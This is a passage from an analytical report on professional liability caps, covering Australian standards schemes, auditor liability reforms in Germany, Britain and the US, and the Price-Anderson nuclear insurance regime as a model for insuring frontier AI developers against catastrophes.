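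If schemes reduce claims, insurance should eventually become cheaper. Sheila Kushe of the valuers' association said that scheme members had not seen a matching fall in premiums. According to Sharpe, insurers prefer to wait until claims fall before charging less. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless list downward pressure on premiums among the benefits. In the Councils' latest figures, average premiums rose for members of seven associations, fell for two and stayed level for four. One year's prices are weak evidence of the schemes' effect, since natural disasters and competition between insurers also affect them.

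The Professional Standards Councils' earlier study, *The benefits of professional standards schemes* (2022), was more favourable. In it, the actuarial firm Taylor Fry examined solicitors in New South Wales, chartered accountants and valuers. Cooper and colleagues report that the study found favourable trends in claims and complaints, and linked the schemes to cheaper and more available insurance. However, complaints and claims rose in all four professional groups in 2024.

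Neither study is independent, and Cooper and colleagues cite no other evaluation of whether schemes reduce claims, premiums or misconduct. Neither study includes engineers, who could provide a useful comparison because their last scheme ended in 2018. If claims against engineers had risen faster than claims against surveyors, who kept their cap, that would be better evidence than interviews.

### The scandals at PwC and KPMG

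The PwC affair began with a partner who advised the federal Treasury on new laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He had signed confidentiality agreements but shared the government's plans with colleagues, who used them to seek work from companies the laws would affect. The Tax Practitioners Board, the government regulator for tax agents, ended his registration and barred him from reapplying for two years.

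The public learned of the case in January 2023. Internal emails became public through the Senate that May. PwC Australia's chief executive stepped down, and the firm sold its government consulting business for one dollar. A Senate committee concluded that PwC had committed a calculated breach of trust. A joint parliamentary committee then opened a wider inquiry into the audit and consulting industry.

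The affair tested what the profession gives in return for the liability cap, such as codes, checks and discipline. The cap was largely irrelevant because the dispute was not over careless advice to a client. Complaints were unlikely to reveal the leak early, because the Treasury did not know about it at first and the companies receiving the information stood to gain from it. The Councils allowed a new chartered accountants' scheme to start in July 2019, three and a half years before the scandal became public.

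The federal government responded by raising the penalties for promoting tax avoidance and strengthening the Tax Practitioners Board. It left the accountants' cap in place and listed their renewed scheme under federal law in June 2025.

The accounting profession tightened some rules. The Professional Standards Councils report that three accounting associations explained changes to their rules on conduct, reporting and discipline in 2024. One association multiplied its maximum fine by five and tripled its required ethics training. A larger fine should deter more misconduct only if members think the association is likely to catch them.

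New allegations followed in March 2026, when Senator Deborah O'Neill told parliament about a whistleblower's claims that KPMG Australia auditors had improperly shared client documents to win more audit work. That June, the joint committee questioned CA ANZ about its disciplinary action and whether the regulation of accountants had failed as a whole (Brownlee, *Senator says KPMG misconduct reflects 'systemic failure' in regulation of profession*, 2026). The hearings also led to questions about the lack of tighter laws (The Business Times, *KPMG Australia spars with lawmakers amid probe into scandal*, 2026). By September, lawmakers were calling for changes to the audit industry (Accounting Today, *KPMG scandal fires up Australian lawmakers to demand audit shakeup*, 2026).

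The Councils renewed the chartered accountants' cap partly because of the steps CA ANZ was taking after the earlier scandals. The KPMG allegations became public 13 months later. This shows how little the Councils may know about large firms when they decide on a renewal. The steps did not necessarily fail, since some of the alleged conduct may predate them. In both cases, the main disclosures came through a government regulator, parliament or a whistleblower.

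Some journalists suggested that the scheme would protect partners who had breached their clients' trust. The Professional Standards Councils replied that the caps do not apply to such claims, and that a professional who breaches a client's trust may also lose insurance cover.

The Councils are right about the exclusions, but it may be unclear whether they apply to some claims. In law, a breach of trust usually means breaking a trustee's duties, which is narrower than betraying a client's confidence. A court might also have to decide whether the cap protects a partner who carelessly supervised a dishonest colleague. The Councils acknowledge that the courts determine liability in each case.

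Few politicians may have been thinking about the cap. Stylianou told Cooper and colleagues that association leaders and the Councils had appeared before several parliamentary committees, where some members seemed not to know what professional standards legislation was for.

### Large losses and self-policing

The main consumer objection is that the people who lose the most recover the smallest share of their losses. Under a $1.5 million cap, a client who loses $1 million can recover all of it, while the South Australian practice's client recovered less than two-fifths of its loss. Defenders of the cap reply that an uninsured solicitor might have paid even less.

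That reply works best when professionals would not insure without a scheme. Solicitors in Victoria must carry professional indemnity insurance through a mandatory insurer whether or not they choose to join the association that runs the scheme, so their clients would have an insured solicitor to sue even without a cap. A scheme can still help clients of a large practice if a $10 million cap makes the practice buy more cover than the law requires. The reply is also weaker for the largest accounting firms, which may have ample money of their own to pay claims.

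Critics also object that associations police their own members. The Professional Standards Councils do not usually investigate complaints about professionals or associations, and instead refer people to the association or another regulator. Adam Awty, chief executive of the Law Institute of Victoria, described the scheme as a "hook" that helps to keep people in a voluntary organisation. An association therefore has a strong reason to satisfy the Councils and keep its scheme, but it loses fees when it expels members.

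The associations seldom police their members alone. In New South Wales, all complaints about solicitors go first to a government commissioner, who refers some of them to the Law Society. The Tax Practitioners Board can act against tax agents whatever their association does, as it did in the PwC case. These regulators make self-policing less dangerous for clients, but they also make it harder to credit the schemes with any improvement in conduct, because they would still oversee these professions if the caps were abolished.

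The same is true of some of the most practical safety work in the Councils' figures. One solicitors' association reported that its members' compulsory insurer had made more than 1,500 visits to practices to advise them on managing risk. An insurer has its own reason to make such visits, since it would have to pay for the mistakes they prevent.

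## Limits on auditors' liability in Germany, Britain and the United States

Researchers cannot use the Australian evidence to separate the effect of a liability cap from the effects of insurers' and regulators' work. Research on company auditors comes closer to doing this. These auditors check a company's annual accounts and give an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Lawmakers have changed auditors' liability on known dates, and listed companies publish their accounts and the auditors' opinions, so researchers can compare what auditors did before and after each change.

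Auditing is also a form of inspection, so these studies show how liability affects inspectors. The company pays the auditor, but investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion, usually without having a contract with the auditor. An auditor that objects to flattering accounts may lose the client, but it may face a lawsuit if it lets them pass and the company fails. Firms that audit AI developers for a fee would be in much the same position.

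Audit firms argue that large claims could put them out of business. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 because of costly lawsuits, as Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan recount in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (2020). The European Commission worried that a ruinous claim could remove one of the four firms that audit most large companies. In 2008 it recommended that member states limit liability for audits of listed companies, except where the auditor intentionally broke its duties. It suggested a cap, a rule that auditors pay only for their own share of a loss, or limits agreed between the auditor and the company.

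When the European Commission recommended in 2008 that member states limit auditors' liability, Germany already had a cap and Britain had just legalised agreements between companies and their auditors to limit it. The United States had made liability proportionate in most federal securities fraud cases in 1995. The recommendation was not binding, and Germany later increased auditors' liability.

### Germany: higher caps after Wirecard

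Section 323 of the German Commercial Code makes auditors liable to the company for careless work but caps the damages. Until July 2021 the cap was €1 million per audit, or €4 million if the company was listed. It applied even to gross negligence, an unusually serious failure of care, according to Baker McKenzie's *The impact of the FISG for auditors in Germany* (2021). Auditors lost the cap only if they intentionally broke their duties. The law applies the cap to all company auditors, whereas Australian accountants have to join a scheme to get one.

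Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that about €2 billion on its balance sheet was missing. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Even if a court had found EY grossly negligent in one of those audits, Germany's statutory cap would have limited its liability for that audit to €4 million, or about 0.2% of the missing sum.

In October 2020 the German government proposed unlimited liability for gross negligence and a cap of €20 million for lesser fault. Its stated aim was to give auditors an incentive to do better work, according to Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited liability for auditors in Germany* (2020). The bill that reached parliament lowered the cap to €16 million for listed companies but still removed the cap for gross negligence at every company. The Bundestag's finance committee kept unlimited liability only for audits of listed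 companies and set new, higher caps for gross negligence in other audits. Parliament passed the law in that form in May 2021. The Audit Committee Institute's *Finanzmarktintegritätsstärkungsgesetz* (2021) lists the final amounts.

| Company audited | Cap before July 2021 | Cap now, ordinary negligence | Cap now, gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | €4 million | €16 million | None |
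| Unlisted bank or insurer | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other company | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

If a careless audit costs a listed company €100 million, the company can now recover €16 million instead of €4 million. If the auditor was grossly negligent, it can recover all €100 million. The remaining €84 million therefore depends on whether the carelessness was gross, and judges may reasonably differ on that. The reform gives auditors a much stronger reason to avoid the worst failures than to avoid ordinary mistakes.

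The higher caps do little to help investors directly. Generally, only the audited company can claim against the auditor, according to Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity*. Shareholders benefit only if the company recovers money and has some left after paying its creditors.

Experts disagreed about whether the change would improve audits. Lenz, a professor of auditing, told the Bundestag that the tougher liability rules would give auditors effective incentives to take care. The auditors' professional institute replied that the financial industry needed a greater sense of responsibility, not more regulation. Baker McKenzie doubted that the law would prevent another scandal and warned that insurers might hesitate to cover the larger risks or might raise their premiums sharply.

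Comparing audits before and after 2021 will not easily settle the argument. The same law doubled the maximum fine on audit firms for breaches of professional duty to €1 million and largely ended anonymity for disciplined auditors. It also cut the time a lead auditor can spend on a listed company, bank or insurer from seven years to five, and barred firms from selling tax advice to such clients while auditing them. If German audits improve, any of these changes could be the reason.

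### Britain: limits that shareholders must approve

British law sets no general cap on auditors' liability, and it voids most terms that would protect an auditor from liability to the company it audits. The *Companies Act 2006* created an exception for a "liability limitation agreement", which can limit what the auditor owes the company for negligence, default, breach of duty or breach of trust during an audit. The limit can be a sum of money, a share of the loss or something else.

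Section 536 of the Act requires shareholders to authorise the agreement. In a public company, they vote either on its main terms before the company enters into it or on the agreement itself afterwards. A private company's shareholders can also waive the need for approval. Each agreement covers only one financial year, and the company must disclose it.

A court can still raise the limit if it is lower than what is fair and reasonable, given the auditor's responsibilities and the standards expected of the profession. If a company agrees to a limit of £5 million and a court decides that £20 million would be fair, the auditor owes up to £20 million. Solicitors Journal predicted that settling the meaning of "fair and reasonable" would take a considerable body of case law, and that auditors could not rely much on any agreement until then.

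Few listed companies signed agreements, partly because the Act does not require the auditor to offer anything in return, such as a lower fee or a more thorough audit. Directors also feared that recommending an agreement could breach their duty to act in shareholders' interests. ICAEW's *Auditor liability limitation agreements*, guidance from the English accountants' institute, describes a legal opinion that recommending an agreement should not by itself increase directors' liability if they give shareholders the information they need. Companies also listed in the United States had a further problem because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regards such limits as incompatible with an auditor's independence.

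The low take-up suggests that companies saw little benefit in giving up their claims when they had a choice. But some may have refused because of the annual vote or the American rules rather than the limit itself. Britain has had too few agreements to show whether limits make auditors careless.

### The United States: proportionate liability in 1995

In the United States, private lawsuits under federal securities law are governed by the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed over President Clinton's veto in December 1995. Most such suits against auditors rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud. To win under this rule, investors have to show that the auditor meant to deceive them or was reckless, not just negligent.

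Before the Act, liability was joint and several, so investors could collect their whole loss from any one defendant. This made auditors attractive to sue, because the company that had issued the false accounts was often bankrupt. Under the Act, a defendant normally pays in proportion to its share of the blame, unless it broke the law knowingly.

If false accounts cost investors $100 million and a jury finds the auditor 20% responsible, the auditor now owes $20 million. If the company is bankrupt and cannot pay the other $80 million, the auditor must pay up to $10 million more, which is half of its own share, with further protection for some small investors. Investors bear the remaining $70 million, much as they would bear a loss above a cap. Under the old rule, the auditor could have owed the full $100 million.

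The Act also made it harder to start a case. Investors must set out detailed facts that support a "strong inference" of the required state of mind before they can demand the auditor's internal documents. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1994 that private investors could not sue anyone merely for aiding a fraud. Studies that compare the years before and after 1995 therefore probably pick up the effects of both changes.

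Robbins argues in *20 Years of Litigation Reform for Accounting Firms* that Congress designed the Act at the accounting firms' request to make them immune from liability for securities fraud. Robbins represents investors in such cases, and immunity is too strong a word, since investors continued to sue auditors and collect settlements. But the Act did reduce what auditors could expect to pay, and it required little of them in return.

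### How auditors behaved after the reform

Auditors must say in their report if they have substantial doubt that a company can survive the coming year. Clients dislike these "going-concern" warnings, which can frighten lenders and investors. An auditor that gives no warning before a bankruptcy is an obvious target for a lawsuit, so weaker liability could lead auditors to give fewer warnings.

Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, summarises his test of this idea with K. Raghunandan. They examined the last audit reports of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After allowing for differences in size, financial stress, missed debt payments and the timing of the reports, they found that auditors were less likely to have warned that a company might fail after the Act than before it. The difference was concentrated among companies under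 low financial stress, where auditors had more discretion.

Every company in the sample went bankrupt, so each missing warning was a bankruptcy that the auditor had not flagged. The Act had also written auditors' duty to assess a company's survival into federal law. If weaker liability caused the decline in warnings, this statutory duty did not fully offset it.

The cause is less certain than the decline. The American economy was booming in the late 1990s, and auditors may honestly have thought that lightly stressed companies would survive. Fewer warnings may also have spared some healthy companies false alarms, but a sample of bankrupt companies would not include them. Still, the SEC shared the concern about incentives, asserting in 2000 that the threat of litigation had fallen since 1994 and that this could influence auditors' behaviour (Geiger and Raghunandan, *Going-concern opinions in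 the "New" legal environment*, 2002).

Lee and Mande, in *The Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, examined companies' accruals, such as sales recorded before the customer pays. Accruals are a normal part of accounting, but they involve judgement, which managers can use to raise reported profits. Researchers estimate a company's normal level of accruals and treat the rest as discretionary. Lee and Mande compared 2,600 companies in the three years before and after the Act. Discretionary accruals that increased profits rose among clients of the six largest audit firms, but not among clients of smaller firms.

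This comparison is more persuasive than a simple before-and-after study because the largest audit firms had the most money to lose in court and so gained most from the reform. A boom that affected all companies equally could not explain the result. However, large audit firms tend to have large clients, whose managers may have had stronger reasons to inflate profits in a rising stock market.

Because the Act affected every company at once, Boone, Khurana and Raman (2011), in *Litigation Risk and Abnormal Accruals*, estimated the risk of an auditor lawsuit separately for each client. They used 67 lawsuits against large audit firms between 1989 and 2007 and a comparison group of clients whose auditors were not sued. Aggressive accounts can attract lawsuits, but the threat of a lawsuit can also make an auditor resist aggressive accounts, so they modelled the two effects together to separate them.

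They found evidence of both effects and estimated that the Act had lowered the risk of lawsuits. They found that the Act increased profit-raising accruals only by lowering the risk of a lawsuit over particular clients, whereas Lee and Mande found a direct effect across the board. Both studies support the idea that auditors become more permissive when they have less reason to fear being sued. With only 67 lawsuits in 19 years, though, the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model.

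Earlier researchers disagreed about whether aggressive accruals lead to lawsuits. Boone and colleagues cite Lys and Watts, who found essentially no link in cases from 1983 to 1994, and Heninger, who found a link in a study of 67 lawsuits from 1984 to 1998. If auditors did not expect aggressive accruals to lead to lawsuits, the threat of lawsuits would give them little reason to object.

Two other comparisons do not depend on the events of 1995. Venkataraman and colleagues studied companies that first sold shares to the public between 1960 and 1993. Accruals were lower in the accounts used for the sale, for which auditors face stricter liability, than in later annual accounts. The second comparison uses a court decision that reduced the risk of shareholder lawsuits in only one part of the United States. Companies based there became more likely to have to correct their published accounts than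 companies elsewhere. This comparison has a proper control group, but the decision protected managers, who prepare the accounts, so it may show little about auditors.

### What happened when inspection increased

Until 2002 American audit firms mostly reviewed each other's work. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom and the collapse of their auditor, Arthur Andersen, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It also restricted the consulting work that auditors can do for the listed companies they audit.

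Liability did not return to its earlier level. Honigsberg and colleagues collected 504 shareholder class actions against auditors from January 1996 to June 2016 and found that lawsuits declined, settlements later declined too, and courts dismissed more claims. From 2012, only 3 to 6% of securities class actions named an auditor. To test whether better audits explained the decline, they looked at companies that had to cut their reported profits by at least 10%. Even after these serious errors, shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor, especially after 2011.

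In 2011, the Supreme Court decided in *Janus v. First Derivative* that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a false statement could be liable under Rule 10b-5 for making it. Some regional courts had previously let investors sue auditors who helped to prepare a client's false statements. Honigsberg and colleagues compared these regions with others that had already required a false statement by the auditor itself. They found strong evidence that the ruling reduced auditors' liability, but much less evidence that a 2007 ruling on what investors must show at the start of a case had changed outcomes. This makes it less likely that the similar requirement in the 1995 Act had a large effect on its own.

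Audits nevertheless seem to have improved after 2002. Honigsberg and colleagues cite a survey in which members of company audit committees said Sarbanes-Oxley had improved audits, and research that found financial reporting had become more cautious. Going-concern warnings also predicted more accurately which troubled companies would go bankrupt. Inspection may have more than made up for weaker liability, but it cannot explain all of the improvement, because managers also faced heavier criminal penalties and auditors had just seen Andersen collapse.

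Robbins argues that audit quality has deteriorated, citing the oversight board's finding of significant deficiencies in one in four audits. The board did not exist before 2002, so there is no comparable figure from before the 1995 Act. Its inspectors also tend to choose riskier audits, which makes the rate a poor estimate for all audits.

Lawsuits still influence auditors who are subject to inspection. UCLA Anderson Review describes an analysis of more than 1,500 securities lawsuits filed from 1996 to 2016, most of them after federal inspections began. When investors sued a company, other clients of the same local audit office began to report more cautiously. Similar companies with different auditors hardly changed their reporting. If inspection had already made auditors as careful as they could usefully be, a lawsuit against another client should have made little difference. But the extra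 caution may not have been an improvement, since accounts that understate profits can also mislead investors.

Weaker liability probably made American auditors less cautious in the late 1990s, when outside inspection was weak and changed little. How much harm this did is less clear, because the studies measure warnings and accruals rather than investors' losses. The later improvement suggests that stronger oversight can offset reduced liability, although no study has separated their effects well enough to show how much inspection would be needed. Researchers could help answer this by using Honigsberg and colleagues' regional comparison to measure audit quality as well as lawsuits.

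None of these reforms made an auditor's protection depend on its inspection results. An American firm with a poor inspection record gets the same proportionate liability as one with a good record, and a German auditor keeps the cap for ordinary negligence no matter how badly it did in earlier reviews. Withdrawing protection after a failed inspection might give auditors a stronger reason to be careful, but it would also make the inspectors' judgement worth a lot of money to the firms they inspect.

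## Nuclear power: capped liability with compulsory insurance and inspection

Owners of American nuclear reactors face closer inspection than auditors do, and a poor result can raise their insurance costs or lead to a shutdown. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability at about $16.3 billion per accident, much more than the cap for auditors. It also requires them to insure against harm to the public and contribute to the cost of one another's accidents. Unlike the Australian caps, this one applies to claims for death and injury, and nearly everyone it affects is a third party. Several writers on AI treat the Act as a model for insuring developers against disasters.

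### Why Congress capped liability

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. A serious accident could have cost a company more than it owned, and insurers had no accident record from which to set a price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that utilities largely refused to enter the business without affordable insurance. Suppliers also worried about liability, because accident victims could have sued the manufacturer of a faulty part. The Department of Energy (2021) describes the Price-Anderson Act as a response to the risk that private industry would withdraw. Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and cap what the industry could owe.

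Under the Act, a reactor's owner takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, so claims from an accident would not bankrupt the maker of a faulty valve. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. A hospital near the reactor would mainly have to show that the release caused its loss, and insurance money would be available to compensate it. Insurers pooled their resources to offer this cover, and their pool, American Nuclear Insurers, is still the only one that sells it.

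The Act has not removed every investor's doubts. In 2026 Japanese lenders hesitated over a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown. American officials orally assured them that they would not be liable, but had not put the promise into legal terms, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

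### Who pays after an accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the two current layers of coverage. Each site must carry the most liability insurance it can buy commercially, which is $500 million. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise each share to $165.9 million. With the surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion, of which the site's insurance provides 3%.

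| Damage to the public from one accident | Paid by the site's insurance | Paid by the owners of all 95 reactors | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor | Nothing |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion, or $165.9 million per reactor | $73.7 billion |

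Owners would pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. After the largest accident in the table, collecting their full share could take almost seven years. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden bill but could delay payments to victims.

Owners owe nothing above the cap. Congress would have to decide whether to provide further compensation, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. The victims of a $90 billion accident would have a right to $16.3 billion and would depend on Congress for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer of insurance, which makes its support sound more dependable than it is.

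The Fukushima disaster of 2011 has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the Japanese government had to step in. Three reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American disaster would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of industry payments. The industry would cover only about half the loss.

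In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. A reactor that gains protection before then keeps it for as long as it operates. Congress can amend the Act at any time, but it doesn't have to reconsider the terms until the extension ends. An Australian association, by contrast, has to justify its cap at least every six years, which gives its regulator regular chances to ask for better safety practice.

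The rules also favor small reactors. A plant made up of six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor for the shared payments, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million after someone else's accident instead of almost $1 billion. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing, because each is below the 100-megawatt threshold. It would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the federal government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million. An AI law that applied only to models above a certain size could produce similar gaps.

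### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, describes how insurers responded in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Money was available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

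Insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. This was about half of the $140 million then available from the first layer, so owners of other reactors contributed nothing. No later accident has exceeded the first layer either, so the Act has a good record of paying modest claims quickly but has never been tested by a catastrophe. It is still unknown whether all the owners could pay their shares, or how Congress would treat victims whose losses exceeded the cap.

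The accident changed inspection more than compensation. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up its own safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

### How regulators, insurers and INPO check safety

A company needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, and the NRC can revoke it. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and can charge more if they find problems. Trout cites research showing that these surcharges correlate with the NRC's reports and with INPO's private safety index, which suggests that insurers can tell safer plants from riskier ones. But the average site paid only about $1.5 million for its liability cover in 2025, so a surcharge is a weak incentive for a company that would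 lose far more from a long shutdown.

INPO sends its own staff and experts from other plants to examine how a plant operates, then grades the plant and recommends changes. It influences insurance mainly through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies it insures. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to carry enough property insurance to stabilise and decontaminate a damaged reactor, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. NEIL is the only company that provides this insurance, it accepts only INPO members, and it uses INPO's inspections when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore struggle to meet the conditions of its federal licence.

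INPO did not have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it during its first five years, until a review by senior executives strengthened it, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. Pressure from INPO can now lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

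A poor grade does not remove the liability cap. According to EBSCO's account of the Act, critics complain that plants keep their protection even after negligence or misconduct. The cap itself therefore gives owners no reason to be careful, so any incentive has to come from the licence, the insurers, INPO and the owner's wish to avoid an accident.

Researchers who have studied INPO generally consider it unusually effective. Its effect on safety is hard to isolate, though, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, objects that INPO pursues safety regardless of cost, and says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability premium.

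INPO may also depend on a strong regulator. Trout cites the argument that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears stricter federal rules. That fear may be fading. *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the NRC, under a presidential order to overhaul its rules by the end of 2026, has started several dozen rule changes, including one that would reduce the reporting of non-emergency events. If INPO's standards hold up while federal rules loosen, that will be better evidence for self-regulation than INPO's record so far.

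### Why owners watch one another

After a $5 billion accident, a company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how well other companies run their reactors.

This reason was not enough on its own. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but Trout points out that owners formed no mutual or effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island. He contrasts a bill that might arrive after an accident with premiums that companies pay in advance. Reputation probably mattered more than either. Three Mile Island cost the other owners nothing in shared payments, but it turned the public and regulators against the whole industry. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also attributes the industry's support for INPO to its recognition that one utility's actions affect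 all the others.

Companies with a shared reputation also have a reason to hide one another's failures. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may make staff more candid with its inspectors but leaves people living near a plant with less information. A similar body for AI developers might learn a lot about dangerous models without telling anyone outside the industry.

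### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for insurance against losses above it. Supporters answer that the public gets a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in their calculation in 1998 and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000.

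The estimates vary so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. For an accident that caused $100 billion of damage above the cap, the expected uncovered loss would be $100,000 per reactor per year if the annual chance per reactor were one in a million, and $10 million if it were one in 10,000.

Experts have disagreed by almost that much about less severe accidents. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, compared with once in 20,000 in a government-commissioned report. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. That rate now looks too high, since it implies an accident about every four years among 95 reactors, and the United States has not had another on the scale of Three Mile Island.

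The estimates also depend on what an owner would pay without a cap. Even without one, a company worth $10 billion could not pay for a $90 billion accident, and victims or taxpayers would bear much of the uncovered loss. Its victims might do better under the Act, because the other owners' payments raise the total to $16.3 billion. A cap without shared payments would not give them this benefit.

Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has brought the government a modest net income. This is weak evidence that the system is cheap, because a promise to help after a rare disaster will look profitable until one happens.

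### The nuclear precedent in AI proposals

Trout made the fullest proposal based on the Act in 2024, suggesting special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, even if it had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Existing law would still cover ordinary claims, such as those involving chatbots and their users.

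He would set the cap well above what a developer could be expected to pay from its own resources. Victims would then lose little from the cap, because the developer would go bankrupt before its payments reached it. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. But he later estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so someone else would have to cover most of a cap that high.

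In his 2025 article, Trout therefore proposes a narrower insurance requirement for the companies that build the largest models. They would have to buy large amounts of cover for specified catastrophes, and a developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned and that covered only itself. He hopes this would lead them to form a mutual like NEIL, which could inspect its members and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. The Three Mile Island accident gives some support to his preference for a mutual, since American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the article.

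Some disasters would be too large for even a mutual insurer to cover. Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government act as insurer of last resort for these disasters and charge developers a fee for each large training run. If officials valued a possible disaster at $500 billion and experts put the chance that a particular run would cause it at one in 10,000, the fee might be $50 million. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the risk would save $25 million.

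He designed this to avoid a weakness in the nuclear fees, which the government calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. An owner could lower its fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

The AI fee would rely on regular surveys of experts, including the developers. Respondents would estimate the risks and predict what others would answer, and those whose answers proved more common than people had predicted would earn more. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if most others do too. Because a developer would want to understate its own risk, officials could leave out its answers when setting its fee.

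The method is an ingenious way to draw out private knowledge, but it rewards answers for how they compare with other people's. If most experts made the same mistake about a new kind of model, there would be no accident record to reveal it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing and that nobody could compensate the victims of a disaster that ended humanity, so for that risk the fee could work only as a deterrent.

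The Price-Anderson Act already contains a different form of state insurance. The Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules. Employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. The state could make a similar offer to AI developers and use fines to replace some of the deterrence lost by covering their liability. It would need inspectors who could find violations before an accident.

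Trout and colleagues, who include insurers and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest that a government could ask for security measures, transparency and premiums in exchange for its backing. They also suggest that it could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of models, which no private inspector could produce. Not every author endorses every proposal. Their list of possible conditions is useful because Congress asked for relatively little when it last extended the nuclear scheme.

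*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers pay the rest. If a developer caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, the others would divide the remaining $200 billion in proportion to the risk each posed, so a company with 40% of their combined risk would owe $80 billion. Friedman models the idea on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails, but it closely resembles the nuclear industry's shared payments.

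The proposal would expand victims' rights to compensation. It is also meant to address the judgment-proof problem, in which a company has little reason to prevent losses it could never pay for. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on audits and share safety tools, perhaps with an exemption from antitrust law. He would normally make a company exhaust its own money before its competitors had to contribute, to stop it from relying on them.

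The nuclear experience is discouraging here, because reactor owners had shared payments for four years before Three Mile Island prompted them to build a serious system of mutual inspection. AI developers compete more directly and guard their methods closely, so they would find it harder to let competitors inspect them. Friedman also suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. That formula would share much of the weakness Trout found in the nuclear fees, because a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would pay no less.

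The shares owed by other AI developers could also be too large to collect. The nuclear scheme keeps each share manageable by capping it at about $166 million per reactor. If an AI catastrophe bankrupted the developer that caused it and also destroyed demand for AI, the other developers might be unable to pay.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor owners accepted strict inspection because they needed a licence to operate, whereas AI developers do not need a federal licence to train or release a model. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) say the Price-Anderson Act shows how a liability cap can encourage voluntary adoption of rigorous safety standards, and suggest that a federal body certify AI developers. But the nuclear standards and insurance were compulsory. Congress offered the cap to persuade companies to build reactors at all, and AI developers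 are already building without one. A legislature would have to offer them a cap in exchange for safety practices, and the Act provides little evidence that this would work.

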